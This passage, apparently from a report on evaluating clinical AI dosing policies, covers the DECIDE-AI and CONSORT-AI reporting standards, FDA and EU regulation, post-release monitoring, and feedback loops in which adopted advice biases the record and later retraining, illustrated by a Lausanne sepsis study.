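Two reporting standards cover these stages. DECIDE-AI is for small, early studies of decision support in live care. Researchers should describe how staff used the system, what errors occurred and what changed during the study. CONSORT-AI extends the general standard for randomised trials. Among other things, researchers should state the software version, how they handled missing or poor-quality inputs, and how the software's output affected decisions.

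These details matter because a result applies only to the policy tested and the way staff used it. Munoz and colleagues found that ICU trials often gave incomplete information about the source of the data, the version of the algorithm and how people interacted with it. A study with a completed checklist is easier to judge but may still be poorly designed.

American law exempts some advisory software from regulation as a medical device if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A complex policy that sets doses in shock would be unlikely to qualify, because doctors have little time to review its recommendations and may have no reasoning to check. Researchers need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as well as an ethics board to test a device that poses a significant risk.

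In the European Union, the risk class of software that guides treatment depends on how seriously its errors could harm patients. A policy for vasopressors would probably belong in one of the two highest classes, and an independent body would have to assess it before the manufacturer could sell it. EU rules don't require a randomised trial in every case. A hospital should therefore ask what evidence that body saw, because permission to sell a policy doesn't prove that it reduces deaths.

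### Monitoring after release

Even a successful trial leaves rare harms undetected. If a policy seriously injures one patient in 1,000, a hospital that treats 500 patients a year would expect one case every two years. Hospitals that use the same policy should therefore pool their reports.

A hospital can get an earlier warning by tracking more frequent signals, such as missing inputs, doses near the safety limits and the share of advice that doctors refuse. A fall in refusals may mean that the advice has improved or that doctors have stopped checking it, so reviewers should regularly read a random sample of accepted recommendations too.

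#### When the record starts to agree with the policy

Once doctors start following a policy's advice, that advice influences the treatments in the record. In the earlier example of 100 patients in the same state, doctors gave dose A to 70 and other doses to 30. Suppose the software now recommends A for everyone, and doctors accept it for 27 of the 30 patients who would otherwise have received other doses. Dose A is then recorded for 97 patients, and the policy's action-matching score rises from 70 to 97 per cent, although the policy has not changed and nobody has shown that A is better.

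If the hospital uses behaviour cloning to retrain the policy on this record, the new policy will recommend A with more confidence. Off-policy evaluation will also have less evidence about other doses, because only three patients received one. At the adoption rate that Ying and colleagues reported, the record would contain a doctor's different choice for only about one recommendation in 95. An error in the original policy could therefore become both the usual treatment and the standard for judging the new policy.

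Software can also change which patients are recorded as having a disease. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection*, a 2026 study from Lausanne University Hospital, compared 97,559 stays on wards that used a sepsis monitoring system with 25,851 on control wards. Sepsis coding increased on the wards with the system but not on the control wards. Mortality among patients the algorithm flagged as having sepsis also fell only where the system was in use.

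The fall in the death rate may reflect better care, but greater awareness of sepsis can also lower the rate by adding milder cases. If 20 of 100 recognised patients die, and staff then recognise another 50 with a 5 per cent risk, mortality falls from 20 to 15 per cent without saving anyone. The Lausanne researchers reduced this problem by using the algorithm's classification instead of the billing codes for this comparison, but the classification could still change if staff order more tests. The death rate among all patients on the ward is harder to distort in this way.

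#### Keeping some decisions independent

The hospital should record the doctor's intended dose, the policy's advice, the dose the patient received and the software version. Each update creates a new policy, so the hospital should repeat the hazard tests and a period of silent running before it shows the new advice to doctors. The FDA allows manufacturers to agree some planned updates in advance, so it is important to know whether the version on sale is still the one researchers tested.

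The hospital can also withhold the advice for a small random group of patients. If it treats 500 patients a year and withholds advice for one in ten, the software will not directly influence the care of 50 patients a year. That is far too few to compare deaths, but at 18 decisions per patient it provides about 900 decisions for estimating how often doctors choose the policy's dose without seeing its advice. The estimate will gradually become less independent of the policy, because doctors may remember its advice for other patients when treating these 50.
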